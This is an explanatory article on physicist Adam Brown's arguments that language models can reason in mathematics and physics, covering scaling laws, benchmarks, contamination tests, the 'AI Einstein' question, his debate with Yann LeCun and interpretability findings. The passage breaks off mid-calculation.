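# Adam Brown's views on AI reasoning in physics and mathematics

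## Before December 2024: from theoretical physics to training language models

Adam Brown is a theoretical physicist who leads Blueshift, a Google DeepMind team that works on scientific and mathematical reasoning in artificial intelligence. In interviews, lectures and a public debate between December 2024 and July 2026, he argued that large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, can reason about mathematics and physics. He also expects them to make their own discoveries, perhaps in time as deep as Einstein's. Brown helps build these models, and his employer sells them.

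### A physicist at Google

Brown studied physics and philosophy at Oxford, took a doctorate at Columbia and held posts in the physics departments at Princeton and Stanford. He taught general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. A short Aspen Center for Physics biography, *Adam Brown*, lists research on the big bang, black holes, quantum computation and space elevators, and gives 2018 as the year he moved to Google. He still had a visiting appointment at Stanford in April 2025, according to the university's notice of a colloquium he gave there, *Artificial General Intelligence and the Future of Physics*.

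His paper on mining black holes is representative of the work. A black hole slowly leaks energy as Hawking radiation, and the time it takes to evaporate grows as the cube of its mass, $M^3$. Earlier physicists had proposed lowering a scoop on a rope to just outside the horizon, the surface from which nothing returns. The scoop would carry away radiation that was about to fall back in, so the evaporation time would grow only as $M$. In *Adam Brown*, a December 2024 podcast episode, Brown explained to Dwarkesh Patel why the scheme fails. A vibration travels along a rope at the speed $\sqrt{T/\mu}$, where $T$ is the tension and $\mu$ the mass per unit length. No vibration can travel faster than light, so $T \le \mu c^2$. Near a black hole, a rope at that limit can support only its own weight. It cannot carry a load, so the evaporation time goes back to $M^3$.

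Other papers, some with the Stanford physicist Leonard Susskind, concern quantum complexity, which is roughly the number of elementary operations a quantum computer needs to prepare a given state. Buteau's *Lessons from Adam Brown* summarises one result, that a state whose complexity is below the maximum is a resource a quantum computer can consume to perform directed computation.

Brown described his change of field to Patel as a move from "retail" physics papers, written one by one, to the "wholesale production of knowledge". He estimated that only 100 to 300 people work in high-energy theory, so a paper that one of them fails to write may stay unwritten for years, while in computer science somebody else soon has the same idea. But he thought a few days of useful work on AI might matter more than all the physics papers he had ever written.

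Patel introduces Brown as a founder and the lead of Blueshift, and the Aspen Center for Physics calls him "a core contributor to Gemini", Google's main family of LLMs. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) signed Google's June 2022 announcement of Minerva, an LLM for quantitative problems, as members of the "Blueshift Team", which then belonged to Google Research. They described the model as the joint work of several teams, so Blueshift can claim a share of it. Brown is not among the Minerva paper's 14 authors, however, and the paper is not evidence of what he himself did.

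### How a language model is made

Brown has given versions of one lecture to general audiences under the title *Training Sand to Think*. The sand is the silicon in computer chips. Aspen Public Radio's *Training Sand to Think* (2026) carries the recording from Aspen, and Video Highlight's *Training Sand to Think* is a machine-generated summary of the version he gave at the Perimeter Institute, a physics centre in Canada. He begins his account of training by explaining that programmers do not write the rules that an LLM follows.

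They begin instead with a network whose connections have random strengths. Fed a stretch of text, the network produces a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. At first these probabilities are worthless. The training program then looks up the token that really came next and shifts each connection slightly, in the direction that would have made that token more probable. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. The usual measure of progress is the average loss over $n$ tokens,

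$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the actual token $x_t$ after seeing the ones before it. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1 in 20 has a loss of about 3.0. At 1 in 8 the loss is about 2.1.

Brown compares this with evolution. According to the technology site The Decoder, he argued in a debate with the AI researcher Yann LeCun that a simple rule, such as leaving more offspring or making smaller prediction errors, can produce great complexity at a large enough scale. The comparison is a reply to the view that a system trained only to predict words must be simple inside, but it doesn't establish what kind of complexity the training produces.

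After this stage, a network continues text rather than answering questions. Developers therefore train it further to be polite and useful, a stage Brown calls "finishing school". The resulting chatbot still works by prediction. *Neural Networks*, an explainer by the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown (unrelated to Adam Brown), compares this to completing a script with the AI's lines torn off. The program predicts the first word of the reply, adds it to the script, and repeats with the longer script.

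That loop is also why written-out reasoning helps. The network does a limited amount of computation for each token, so a model that must answer at once can do little work first. If it writes intermediate steps, each step becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next. One of Minerva's problems asks where a line parallel to $y = 4x + 6$ crosses the vertical axis if it passes through the point (5, 10). The model wrote down the slope, 4, then the equation $y - 10 = 4(x - 5)$, simplified this to $y = 4x - 10$, and set $x$ to zero to get −10. In the Minerva paper, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) elicited such solutions by putting four worked examples before each competition problem. They also had the model solve each problem many times and took the most common answer. This works because wrong solutions tend to give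 different answers, while correct ones give the same answer.

### What more computing power buys

Physicists had a large part in the next step, as Brown likes to point out. Around 2020 researchers found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as computing power grows, and in his telling this regularity persuaded investors to pay for much larger models. The physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured it in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). When the size of the network and the amount of data grow suitably along with the computing power $C$, their law is

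$$L(C) \approx \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05},$$

with $C_0$ a constant fitted to the measurements. Take a model with a loss of 3.0. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89, and brings it to 2.67. A thousand times the computing power brings it to 2.12, which moves the typical probability of the right token from 1 in 20 to better than 1 in 9. Halving the loss takes $2^{20}$ times the computing power, about a million times as much.

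The returns are thus dependable but very expensive. Brown credits better algorithms as well as computing power for the progress. The formula predicts a model's loss, but it doesn't show how low the loss must be before the model starts to solve algebra problems, so Brown turns to test scores to assess abilities.

### MATH and GPQA

The abstracts of Brown's talks give a rough idea of how quickly LLMs have improved. According to the abstract of his April 2025 talk at Stanford University, LLMs leapt "from preschooler to undergraduate and beyond" in half a decade. The abstract of his June 2026 talk at the Perimeter Institute, also titled *Artificial General Intelligence and the Future of Physics* (2026), has "graduate student" in place of "undergraduate".

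The first benchmark in his series is MATH, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021. It has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, each with a final answer that a program can check. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90% on a sample, and a computer science doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40%. The best language model scored 6.9%.

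A year later Minerva reached 50.3%. Lewkowycz and colleagues started from PaLM, a general-purpose Google model in three sizes, and trained it further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers, taking care to keep the formulas that ordinary text cleaning strips out. Their results on MATH separate the effects of size, data and repeated attempts:

| Share of MATH problems solved | 8 billion parameters | 62 billion | 540 billion |
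|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 1.5% | 4.4% | 8.8% |
| Minerva, one attempt | 14.1% | 27.6% | 33.6% |
| Minerva, most common answer | 25.4% | 43.4% | 50.3% |

The smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM with about a sixtieth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, chiefly the strengths of its connections). Size helped in every row, but training on mathematical text helped more, and taking the most common of many answers added between 11 and 17 points without further training. Scale therefore explains only part of the rise in MATH scores.

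Another weakness of the grading was that it checked only the final answer. Lewkowycz and colleagues read the middle-sized model's solutions to 100 problems and estimated that about 8% of its correct answers came from faulty or incomplete reasoning. At the hardest of the five difficulty levels, the figure was 30%.

By 2024 models had passed 90%. According to Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5, a version specialised in mathematics scored 91.1%. It made 256 attempts at each problem and then selected an answer.

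Brown's second benchmark, GPQA, tests graduate science rather than school competition problems. David Rein and colleagues published it in 2023. It has 448 multiple-choice questions, which specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote so that the answers would be hard to look up. Other specialists in the same field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting slips they later recognised; Brown's "around 70%" lies between the two. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even with free use of the web and more than half an hour per question. Random guessing would score 25%, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, scored 39%.

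According to Video Highlight, Brown told the Perimeter audience that models had near-perfect scores by early 2025. That somewhat overstates the results, since OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024, scored 87.7% on GPQA's most carefully vetted questions, though this was still well above the specialists' score. Both GPQA and MATH are now saturated, meaning that strong models score too close to the top for the tests to distinguish them. Brown told Patel that a few years earlier his colleagues could take standard high-school problems off the internet and watch the models fail. By the end of 2024 they had to hire people with doctorates, who might come up with one great problem a day.

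### Had the models memorised the answers?

High scores mean little if a model has already seen the answers, and LLMs are trained on web text that includes many solved competition problems. One counterargument, which the computer scientist Sanjeev Arora makes in slides from Princeton University (2025), is that a model has too few parameters to memorise its whole training set. But it could still store a few thousand frequently copied test problems, and earlier studies had shown that language models memorise some of their training data.

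Lewkowycz and colleagues therefore looked for memorised answers directly. They took 100 problems that Minerva solved with the most agreement between attempts, searched the mathematical web pages in its training data for similar passages, and read the 250 closest matches. None contained any of the problems. They then changed either the wording or the numbers in twenty problems that the model had solved. Its accuracy should have dropped on the altered versions if it had been reciting, but they saw no clear drop. They also discarded every solution that closely resembled the official one, and the scores did not fall much. These results count against simple recitation, though twenty problems is a small sample and the researchers were testing a model they had built.

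Brown's own reply in the lecture rests on look-alike tests, in which researchers write new problems of the same kind and compare models' scores on the old and new sets. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI reported a large test of this kind in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They commissioned about 1,200 word problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic questions, and kept the new problems unpublished. Some families of models did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new problems, probably because they had trained on the old questions or close copies, so the objection had some truth in it. The leading models, including Gemini, GPT and Claude, did little or no worse, and even the worst affected models still solved many problems they could not have seen.

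Memorized answers therefore explain very little of the strongest models' scores, at least in school arithmetic. Memorized methods may explain more, because new word problems about trains or apples can be solved with the same few techniques as old ones, and a model that had learned only those techniques would pass. Harder problems make a better test, provided they have never been on the web. Brown had such problems in the final exam from his graduate course on general relativity at Stanford, which he had never published and had been giving to each new generation of models.

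## December 2024: how far language models were from inventing general relativity

Brown told Patel, in *Adam Brown — Bubble universes, space elevators, & AdS/CFT*, that models scored zero on that exam in late 2021 and did about as well as a weak student two years later. By the time the episode came out, on 26 December 2024, they got nearly everything right, and he was retiring the exam. In his June 2026 talk he put the final score at 100%, according to Video Highlight.

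Brown allowed that the exam may be easy for a graduate course. Other people also cannot check the marking, because the questions are kept secret to keep them out of training data. But Patel knew of a similar result from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's introductory course on quantum computing, in which GPT-4 had earned a B or an A−.

Passing such an exam takes more than remembering formulas. Brown divides solving a physics problem into two steps. The solver first uses knowledge of physics to turn the words into a mathematical question, and then answers it. He thinks the first step is the one that would be hard for other kinds of software.

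Suppose an exam asks how much faster a clock runs on a shelf than on the floor one metre below. Special relativity, Einstein's theory of 1905, has a well-known formula for the slowing of moving clocks. Neither clock is moving, so a student who picks that formula gets zero and has failed before doing any algebra. What helps is the idea that a room standing on the Earth is equivalent to a room in a rocket that accelerates upwards at $g = 9.8$ m/s². Let the lower clock send up a flash of light at each tick. A flash takes a time $h/c$ to climb the height $h$, and meanwhile the shelf gains an extra speed $v = gh/c$. The shelf is running away from the light, so the flashes reach it further apart than they set out, by the fraction

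$$\frac{v}{c} = \frac{gh}{c^2}.$$

Measured from the shelf, the lower clock runs slow by that fraction. The second step is arithmetic. If $h$ is one metre, the fraction is $9.8/(3.0\times10^8)^2$, or about $1.1\times10^{-16}$, so the upper clock gains about 3.4 nanoseconds a year on the lower one.

### What physicists used the models for

By December 2024, Brown said, his colleagues were using language models a great deal as assistants, though three years earlier the models had been of no value to physicists. Asking a model to quantize gravity, which means combining general relativity with quantum mechanics, was still no use. Models worked well for literature search, because a physicist could describe a half-formed idea and get back the relevant papers. They were also good tutors for advanced topics that textbooks cover badly, and professors could ask them basic questions without embarrassment.

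Brown's own example came from LIGO, the observatory that detects gravitational waves with laser beams. LIGO uses squeezed light, a quantum state of light with less uncertainty in one property and more in another. Brown had tried to explain why LIGO uses it and found that he didn't understand the reason himself. He asked a model, and its answer identified exactly where his reasoning went wrong.

Patel wondered whether one of the thousand or so papers on the subject already contained that correction. Brown didn't know. He said models also find bugs in code that presumably nobody has written before, so they don't necessarily have a stored correction for every error. But he said they were typically weak on topics with only a handful of papers, and a theory that nobody has invented yet has none.

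### What Einstein had to work out

Patel asked how far the models were from the kind of reasoning that led Einstein to general relativity. Brown replied that inventing the theory from the physics of about 1900 may be the last thing they learn to do, "the terminal step". He said the timing was unclear but suggested "perhaps in 10 years". He had not yet seen even a toy version of such an invention. Patel released the exchange separately as *How Far Are We From An AI Einstein?* on 1 January 2025.

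Brown spelled out what the step involved when he returned to the podcast in July 2026. As he explained to Patel, Einstein began from a conflict. Newton's law makes the force between two masses $M$ and $m$ depend on the distance $r$ between them at that moment:

$$F = \frac{GMm}{r^2}.$$

Under Newton's law of gravity, if something jolted the Sun, its pull on the Earth would change instantly, whereas light from the Sun takes eight minutes to arrive. This conflicts with special relativity, which rests on the principle that nothing travels faster than light. Einstein and many of his contemporaries thought Newton's law had to change.

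Newton's law of gravity can't be repaired in the obvious way, by modeling it on Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. The force between electric charges has the same inverse-square form and also seems to act instantly, but it is only part of Maxwell's theory, which adds magnetic forces and respects the speed of light. In that theory like charges repel, so the same mathematics applied to gravity would make the Sun push the Earth away.

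Einstein found his clue in another difference between gravity and the electric force. A particle's electric charge doesn't depend on its mass. A neutron, for example, is far heavier than an electron but has no charge. In gravity, mass itself acts as the charge. The gravitational mass $m$ in Newton's law of gravity equals the inertial mass $m$ in $F = ma$, which measures resistance to acceleration. The two cancel, leaving $a = GM/r^2$ for every object, so a feather and a brick fall together in a vacuum. Newton's theory doesn't explain the equality of the two masses, though Newton confirmed it to about one part in 1,000, and physicists had confirmed it to one part in a billion by Einstein's time.

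Inertial forces are automatically proportional to inertial mass. Brown demonstrated one by swinging a bucket of water in a vertical circle. To someone moving with the water, a centrifugal force of $mv^2/r$ presses it against the bottom of the bucket, even when the bucket is upside down. The $m$ is inertial mass because the force is only the water's tendency to keep moving in a straight line. In 1907 Einstein asked whether gravity might also be an inertial force. If so, gravitational and inertial mass would have to be equal rather than being equal by coincidence.

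Inertial forces appear only when something departs from a straight line. If gravity is one of them, a person sitting in a chair, who feels gravity, must be following a bent path through space and time, while a piece of chalk tossed into the air must be travelling straight. Brown compared this to the map on an aeroplane's seat-back screen, where the shortest route from San Francisco to London looks curved because the map shows a curved Earth on a flat surface. If space and time are curved, the chalk's arc can be the straight path. Einstein took until 1915 to turn this into a complete theory.

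### Does "interpolation" explain anything?

Brown granted that language models are "in some sense" just interpolators, but he argued that they could invent general relativity because "the level of abstraction at which they're interpolating keeps going up". At a low level, a model fits new numbers into a familiar kind of word problem. At a higher level, it treats a clock on a shelf as a clock in a rocket. Brown said that at a high enough level, getting from Newton to general relativity is presumably interpolation too.

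In mathematics, interpolation has a clear limit. Measurements at 1 and 3 support an estimate at 2, but not one at 10. Brown's use of the word has no such limit, because for any success one can look for a level of abstraction at which the answer lies between things already in the training data. Used that way, "interpolation" could describe any discovery and would not explain why a model solves one problem and fails at another.

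The idea is more informative when it predicts that models will solve problems resembling known ones before problems that need distant analogies. Their progress from school algebra to a graduate exam fits that prediction. Einstein's case fits it in part. Centrifugal force, the equality of inertial and gravitational mass, and the geometry of curved surfaces were all in print by 1900, but so was the analogy with electromagnetism, which was more obvious and led to the wrong answer. Calling general relativity a combination of known patterns leaves out how Einstein chose among them, and Brown himself says Einstein's genius was in seeing which clue mattered.

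Brown also suggested a more concrete sign of progress. He hopes that better models will devise their own representations, because breakthroughs in physics have often come from a new way of writing things down. Under Einstein's summation convention, for instance, $g_{\mu\nu}\,dx^\mu dx^\nu$ stands for a sum of sixteen terms. A model that devised a new representation unprompted would be stronger evidence of progress than a model that passed another exam.

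Zahavy, a colleague of Brown's at Google DeepMind, rejects the idea that discovery is any kind of pattern-fitting. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses general relativity as the test case. Zahavy argues that Einstein had too few observations to reach the theory by induction, and could not have deduced its axioms because deduction starts from axioms. That leaves abduction, which means proposing a new hypothesis to explain something puzzling, and Zahavy holds that an LLM is "structurally incapable" of it.

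The historical part of this argument is strong, but the conclusion about LLMs doesn't follow from it. Training is a form of induction over text, and that alone doesn't settle what the trained network can compute. Brown's comparison with evolution applies here too, since evolution produced brains that form hypotheses through trial and error.

Brown also concluded that a machine capable of inventing general relativity will have "fully encompassed human intelligence". This assumes that machines acquire abilities in a fixed order, with the hardest for humans coming last. But later in the interview he told Patel that language models and humans have different strengths and weaknesses.

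### Patel's objection and the chess comparison

Patel pointed out that the models' enormous knowledge made their lack of discoveries puzzling. A reasonably bright person who had memorised almost every field might notice that magnesium affects some process in the brain, that the same process plays a part in headaches, and that magnesium might therefore help with headaches. If the models had not made such connections, perhaps they were less intelligent than their exam results suggested.

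Brown largely agreed. He said a human who had read and retained as much would probably be stronger, and he compared the models to chess programs. A program that plays at a given human's level examines far more positions than the human because it judges each one less well. By analogy, a model may match a physics student's marks by using much more knowledge and less judgement. That would explain the missing discoveries, and it also means that an exam score is a weaker guide to a model's ability than to a person's.

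The later history of chess is more encouraging for Brown. Traditional engines such as Stockfish judged positions by features that people had selected, as the essay *chess as the model game* explains. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to judge positions by playing against itself, and it beat Stockfish while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. So a machine can acquire judgement, at least in a game that always ends in a clear win, loss or draw.

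Brown developed the comparison with chess in his June 2026 talk. According to Video Highlight's summary, he still rated computers strong in tactics, speed and search but weak in strategy, or "taste", and he noted that mathematics and physics offer far more possibilities than chess. Neural networks need many more practice games than people do, but they play them much faster. A trained program also keeps its skill, whereas each new human player has to learn from the beginning. Chess programs kept improving after passing the best humans, and the humans improved too. Today's leading players learn from the programs and are better than past champions, though still weaker than the machines.

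He added that chess has become more popular since computers surpassed human players, and he expects something similar in science. This part of the comparison is doubtful, because people watch chess to see other people compete, while most people who fund physics want the results.

### Why physics has no quick test for a theory

Patel proposed having a thousand copies of a model each start from a different set of observations, reason for a year, and submit their best theory. Brown asked how anybody would pick the winner. If someone claims to have a faster sorting algorithm, running and timing it serves as a verifier that settles the matter. A computer that came up with special relativity could check that the theory was mathematically consistent, but somebody would have to do an experiment to detect the slowing of moving clocks. Human physicists have no such verifier either. Professors at prestigious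 universities disagree about which ideas deserve work, and they can take a long time to agree.

Patel suggested checking each theory against the vast stores of telescope data. Brown answered with the history of astronomy. Ancient astronomers explained the motions of the planets with epicycles, small circles whose centres travel along larger circles. In modern notation, a planet's position in the plane is

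$$z(t) = \sum_k r_k\, e^{i\omega_k t},$$

where each term is a circle of radius $r_k$ turning at a rate $\omega_k$. With enough circles the sum can follow almost any repeating path as closely as one likes, so a good fit reveals little about the cause of the motion. The first Sun-centred systems also used epicycles and, Brown said, fitted the data no better than the Earth-centred ones. A program that optimised only for fit would have had no reason to move the Sun.

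An experiment by the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues supports this. According to 张 (2026), *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, which cites a report in *Nature*, they trained a model on many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned from the data, but when the researchers looked for the law of gravity behind what it had learned, they found a different wrong law for each system. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* draws a relevant distinction between Kepler's description of the orbits and Newton's explanation of them. However, the model had trained only on orbits, so the result shows what fitting data can miss but is little evidence about an LLM that has also trained on physics textbooks.

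Brown's remedy is to teach the models beauty, which he considers a reliable guide in the history of science, but the record is more mixed. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* that the ancient astronomers were also following an ideal, the perfection of circular motion, so beauty helped produce the epicycles. In the same interview, Brown mentioned that many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find supersymmetry, which they admired for its elegance, but the collider found no sign of it.

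Shalyt and colleagues put more weight on compression, which means explaining more phenomena with a simpler mathematical structure. They agree with Zahavy that Einstein worked by abduction, but they see no fundamental limit on machine creativity. They think new ideas are easy to produce and the rare skill is estimating which ones are worth pursuing. Physicists rarely write down how they do this, so models have little text to learn it from. As of July 2026, they knew of no AI system that had successfully introduced a new principle or mathematical framework into physics.

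General relativity was easier to check than Brown's answer implies. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein's theory gave the right value with no adjustable number, although he had not built it to fit this figure. A computer given the finished equations could have confirmed them from old records. But in 1907 Einstein had only a promising idea about gravity and inertia, and a computer could not have determined from any record that the idea was worth eight more years of work.

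### Models trained only on old text

A current LLM cannot take Brown's test fairly, because its training text includes a lot of material about Einstein's work. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a model to reason as if the year were 1900 does not reliably remove its later knowledge.

Disguising the physics is hard too. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model had to say which of two rival accounts reinterpreted the evidence. When the researchers named the episodes, the model chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials. When they replaced every identifier with an arbitrary one, its accuracy fell to 48%, no better than chance. Accuracy on special relativity, however, stayed at 100%, because the expression $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$ reveals the theory whatever the symbols are called.

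The alternative is to train a model from scratch on old text. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity. The closest published attempt is by Michael Hla, an independent researcher, whose *Machina Mirabilis* project used only text from before 1900. According to Hla's notes on one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the base model learned from 22 billion tokens of old text and then from physics texts. Hla next used reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, to train it to reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain.

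Hla asked the model about several of these observations and also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which contains much of the 1907 idea. 张 reports that the model mostly failed and tended to imitate the phrasing of old books without connecting the phenomena. Its best answer was about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. It suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's light quanta.

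The failure looks worse because Hla had already picked out the anomalies, which was a large part of Einstein's achievement. But the model was tiny. *GPT-1905*, a related model with a later cutoff, has 3.29 billion parameters, less than half as many as the smallest PaLM model, which could solve hardly any of the MATH problems. Nobody would expect a network of that size to invent general relativity, so its failure is hardly evidence about larger ones.

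Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a larger model, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. They quote Hassabis's question but cannot answer it with this model, because its cutoff comes 15 years after the theory. Their account shows how hard the test is to run properly. Despite their filtering, the model had information about the Second World War and the United Nations. Old pages also scan badly. For the same computing power, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts.

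Levine and colleagues tested whether the model could learn something that came after its time. After seeing a few examples of Python, a modern programming language, it wrote some correct one-line programs. It also changed a plus to a minus in a program that encodes a message, which turned it into one that decodes the message. The writer Robin Sloan tried a harder idea, asking the model whether electric circuits might correspond to George Boole's logic, the insight that Claude Shannon published in the late 1930s. It answered that they do not. Sloan calls the test unfair because the model had no training in extended reasoning.

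*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents a model with a suitable cutoff date, so the date is no obstacle in itself. The shortage of text is more serious. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A 1911 cutoff would leave less text, and even the original ChatGPT was far weaker than the models that passed Brown's exam.

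Researchers have therefore also tested models on smaller leaps. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes a 110-million-parameter model trained on Earth-centred astronomy. It sometimes produced fragments about a moving Earth but never a coherent argument for a Sun-centred system, probably because a model that small cannot sustain an explanation over several sentences. In *Nothing from Something* (2026), researchers trained models built like GPT-2, an early LLM, on arithmetic without the number zero, then gave them problems that required it. The models had difficulty with this step, but those first trained on ordinary language did better. This gives some support to Brown's view that patterns from one domain can help with a new concept in another, though zero is a much simpler concept than curved spacetime.

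## 2025: the debate with Yann LeCun on whether language models understand

On 16 November 2025 Brown defended language models in a public debate with Yann LeCun, a persistent critic of the technology. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for work on neural networks. In the month of the debate, he announced that he was leaving Meta, where he was chief AI scientist. The physicist Janna Levin moderated the debate at Pioneer Works, an arts and science centre in Brooklyn. The recording appears in its *Deep Thoughts of Artificial Minds*.

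Early on, Levin asked both men whether LLMs understand meaning. Brown answered yes and LeCun answered "sort of", according to *Do LLMs Understand?*, Thoughtful Technologist's notes on the debate. LeCun granted that the models are useful and know more facts than any person, but he called their understanding superficial because it comes from text and isn't grounded in the physical world. Brown's evidence came mostly from mathematics, so it could be sound without refuting LeCun's objection.

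### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

Brown pointed to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for pre-university students. Contestants write full proofs for six new problems over two days, with up to seven points for each problem. Graders read the whole argument, so a model can't score with a lucky final answer, as Minerva sometimes did on MATH.

In July 2025 an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode that explores several lines of reasoning at once, solved five of the six problems and earned 35 of 42 points. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that it worked from the official problems in ordinary language and within the contestants' 4.5-hour limit. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's systems had earned 28 points, but experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages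 such as Lean, in which a computer can check proofs, and the computation took two to three days.

Google trained the 2025 model further on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving, gave it a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions. IMO coordinators graded the proofs but did not examine the system behind them. Students also prepare with old problems and tips, so this help was not unfair, but it makes the result weaker evidence of how an ordinary chatbot reasons. Luong and Lockhart thank Brown, among many others, for support, collaboration and advice, but do not list him among the project's leads and key contributors.

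Brown told the audience that only about a dozen people had done better than Gemini, according to both Thoughtful Technologist and TeamDay's *Do LLMs Understand?*, another summary of the debate. But IMO's *Results* rank students with 35 points, Gemini's score, 27th out of 630 contestants, so 26 students scored higher. Gemini's score was the lowest that earned gold, and 46 of the 72 gold medallists had the same score. NDTV (2025) reported that five contestants had full marks. The rankings cover only school students, since professional mathematicians cannot enter.

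In the problem that Gemini missed, the goal is to cover a grid of 2,025 by 2,025 squares with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving exactly one bare square in every row and column. The best arrangement uses 2,112 tiles, while the obvious one, with the bare squares along the diagonal, uses 4,048. Most students scored nothing on this problem either. It is hard largely because solvers have to think of an unfamiliar arrangement, which is closer to what Brown hopes models will do in physics than the routine parts of a proof are.

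Models closed the remaining gap within a year. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported that a Chinese social media company's model earned a perfect score in July 2026. Huawei announced the same result for its own system, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), and only seven of the 666 human contestants matched it. Brown had overstated the 2025 result, but eight months after the debate no student scored higher than the best models.

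### How a model adds 36 and 59

Testing a model on a new problem rules out a memorised answer but doesn't show what the model does instead. On that question, Brown said that researchers had looked inside the networks and found circuits for mathematics that nobody had programmed. A circuit is a group of connected units that together carry out a computation. Researchers can freeze an artificial network, replay it and alter single units, which they cannot do with a living brain.

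*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traces how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The model uses two paths at the same time. One path adds a number near 36 to a number near 60 and estimates the total at about 92. The other ignores the tens and works like a table of last digits, in which a 6 and a 9 give a sum ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

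The method works because numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so an estimate off by less than five is enough to pick the right one. Children instead learn to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. Claude's rough estimate replaces the carrying because it rules out 85.

Lindsey and colleagues also suppressed parts of the circuit to check that the model was using them. They found the same table of last digits active in text with no written sum, such as a list of journal citations where the model had to predict a year from a volume number. This is good evidence for Brown's position, because training to predict the next token had produced a method of calculation, and the model applied part of it without being asked to do arithmetic.

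It's still a small sum, and the model may use a very different method for a long proof. The researchers studied a simplified stand-in for the network and got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When they asked Claude how it had added the numbers, it described carrying the 1. It had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but learned to add in some other way. A model's account of its reasoning is therefore poor evidence of how it reasons, though the mismatch doesn't show a lack of understanding, since people often misdescribe their own mental steps too.

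### LeCun's case against predicting everything

LeCun did not dispute the circuits, according to TeamDay. His objection was that the method which produced them suits text and little else. At each step an LLM chooses from a fixed list of perhaps 100,000 tokens, so it can give every one of them a probability. The next moment of a video has no such list. Even a tiny grey picture of 100 by 100 dots, with 256 shades for each dot, has

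$$256^{10{,}000} \approx 10^{24{,}000}$$

possible versions. The Decoder quotes LeCun as calling the future "basically an infinite list of possibilities".

A page of text also has an astronomical number of possible versions, so large numbers alone don't settle the matter. An LLM handles them by predicting one token at a time, and programmers can divide pictures into pieces too. The stronger part of LeCun's argument concerns unpredictable details that nobody needs. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll one metre to the left or right. A program trained to minimize its average squared error will predict the middle, where the ball never goes. Across a whole video, such predictions produce a blur. A program that models each possibility separately avoids the blur but uses much of its computation on details such as leaves and shadows.

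In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun recalls having concentrated on video in the belief that a system which mastered it could do everything. Video then proved much harder than text. LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary of the missing part instead of the part itself. If $x$ is what the system sees and $y$ is what researchers hide from it, training reduces

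$$\lVert P(E(x)) - E(y) \rVert,$$

where the encoder $E$ turns video into a list of numbers and the predictor $P$ guesses one list from the other. The encoder can then leave out the leaves. It could also cheat by giving the same list for every video, which would make prediction perfect and useless, so developers have to add a safeguard against that.

Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* discusses this proposal and a working version, V-JEPA 2, which Meta published in June 2025. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. The trained model could plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training data.

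### A child's bytes and Brown's cat

LeCun's best-known argument compares an LLM with a four-year-old. The model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, or roughly $10^{14}$ bytes of text, which a person would need half a million years to read. A child who has been awake for 16,000 hours, about eleven hours a day for four years, has taken in the same amount through the eyes if the optic nerves carry

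$$\frac{10^{14}\ \text{bytes}}{16{,}000 \times 3{,}600\ \text{s}} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{6}\ \text{bytes per second},$$

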